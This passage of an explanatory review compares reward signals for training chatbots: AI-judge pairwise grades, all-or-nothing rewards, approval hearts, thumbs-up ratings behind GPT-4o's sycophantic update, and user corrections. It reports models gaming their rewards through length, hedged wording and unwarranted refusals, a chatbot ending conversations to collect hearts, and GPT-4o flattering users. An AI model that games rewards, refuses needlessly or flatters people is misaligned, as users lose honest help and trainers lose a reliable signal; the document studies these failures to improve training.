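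During training, an AI judge used the nine qualities to compare each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model, and gave one of five grades from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored". This worked better than scoring answers one at a time, because the individual scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. Training rescales the rewards within each group, so a narrow range is not harmful in itself, but it makes real differences easier for noise and other reward terms, such as a length penalty, to obscure.

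The model still exploited its reward under the pairwise format. Reflection AI added the length penalty because the judge favoured long answers, and the company also had to penalise needless follow-up questions and unwarranted refusals. With the first version of the recipe, Beam's scores in the company's separate tests peaked early and then collapsed. The final version did better. The judges predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time.

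In two other parts of the pipeline, Reflection AI deliberately discarded detail. Some prompts came with a list of about 22 requirements, and a response earned a reward of 1 only if it met every one. A response that missed one requirement got the same reward as one that missed them all. This produced fully correct responses more often than averaging the scores for each requirement did. With an average, a model can ignore the hardest requirement and lose less than 5% of the reward. However, the company judged the methods by how often responses met every requirement, which is what the all-or-nothing reward measures.

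For factual questions, Reflection AI began with a five-level reward that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the model, Beam, learned to exploit this. The company switched to three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Extra detail in feedback is therefore not always an advantage, because a judge may measure it badly and a model can exploit the errors. In both cases the feedback came from AI judges, and the report gives no figures for the rejected designs.

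### Approval buttons

Buttons provide feedback from actual users at almost no cost. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so finding two answers to the same prompt with different reactions would have been very hard. The researchers instead trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart, then combined its reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

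They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. In the most extreme cases, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 28 extra per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that helpfulness was maintained, which is hard to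 reconcile with its 16% fall.

A heart doesn't show what the user liked about a message, which part they liked or whether another answer would have been better. A missing heart is even harder to interpret because most satisfied users press nothing, yet every message without a heart was a negative example in the training data. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

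OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

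A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at that moment, but not whether the advice turned out well or whether they liked it because it was useful or because it agreed with them. OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. It tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. The results were good, as they would be if the model had learned to please people. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

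The episode is weak evidence about the effect of any one kind of feedback, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a version of the model trained without the new reward. The experiment by Han and colleagues is much better evidence that optimising for approval can distort a chatbot's behaviour, because they varied only the weight on the approval signal.

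The episode is also weak evidence about pairwise preferences, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer. OpenAI doesn't say what form its main reward signal took. Comparisons might not have prevented the problem, since annotators can also prefer the more flattering of two answers. Lambert lists sycophancy among the known biases of preference data.

### Follow-up messages as corrections

Users also correct assistants during ordinary conversation. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched sessions with AI agents for a list of correction phrases and found that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. More than half of the corrections it classified concerned lost context, such as the agent forgetting something the user had said earlier. A pair of answers can show this kind of error only if the record includes the earlier conversation.

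In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of messages, users retried a request and gave some feedback, while in only 1.25% they expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. Overall, such retries were about 21 times as common as expressions of satisfaction, which is a problem for any method that needs examples of approval.

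Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's correction. They labelled the rewrite as better than the original and trained the model on the pair with DPO. The prompt came with a summary of the user's apparent preferences, drawn from past conversations. As a control, they had the model write a new answer without seeing the correction or the original answer. The first column of results shows how often an AI judge, assessing from the user's perspective, preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

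| Training | Win rate on users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

The difference between the last two rows, which measures what the users' words added, is 5.7 points on their own conversations and about one point or less on the general benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from training on these prompts, with or without the users' words. Ten people each judged 50 responses and preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the control.

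The corrections were of little use without heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. In an ablation, training improved the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 without it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which also builds new answers from users' complaints, describes such feedback in its title as a noisy learning signal. But filtering also discards a user's unusual request if the reward model scores the resulting rewrite below the original.

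To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones that Llama wrote to fit the conversation. This weakens the data further, because users were complaining about the original answers, and their complaints may not apply to the replacements.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on WildChat conversations, but instead of making pairs, they scored each word of an answer using the user's next message. Their main results came from a subset chosen for its feedback, about 3% of the collection. When they used random conversations instead, Qwen3 8B's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score on hard technical prompts was slightly lower than before this training. Unrelated follow-up messages did little harm because they barely changed the probabilities of the words in the answer.

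These two studies almost allow a comparison between training on corrections as pairs and training on them in their original form, but they used different models, filters and selections of conversations. Llama 3.1 8B also started with a much lower AlpacaEval score than Qwen3 8B, so it had more room to improve. Measuring how much is lost by using pairs would require training the same model both ways on the same messages.
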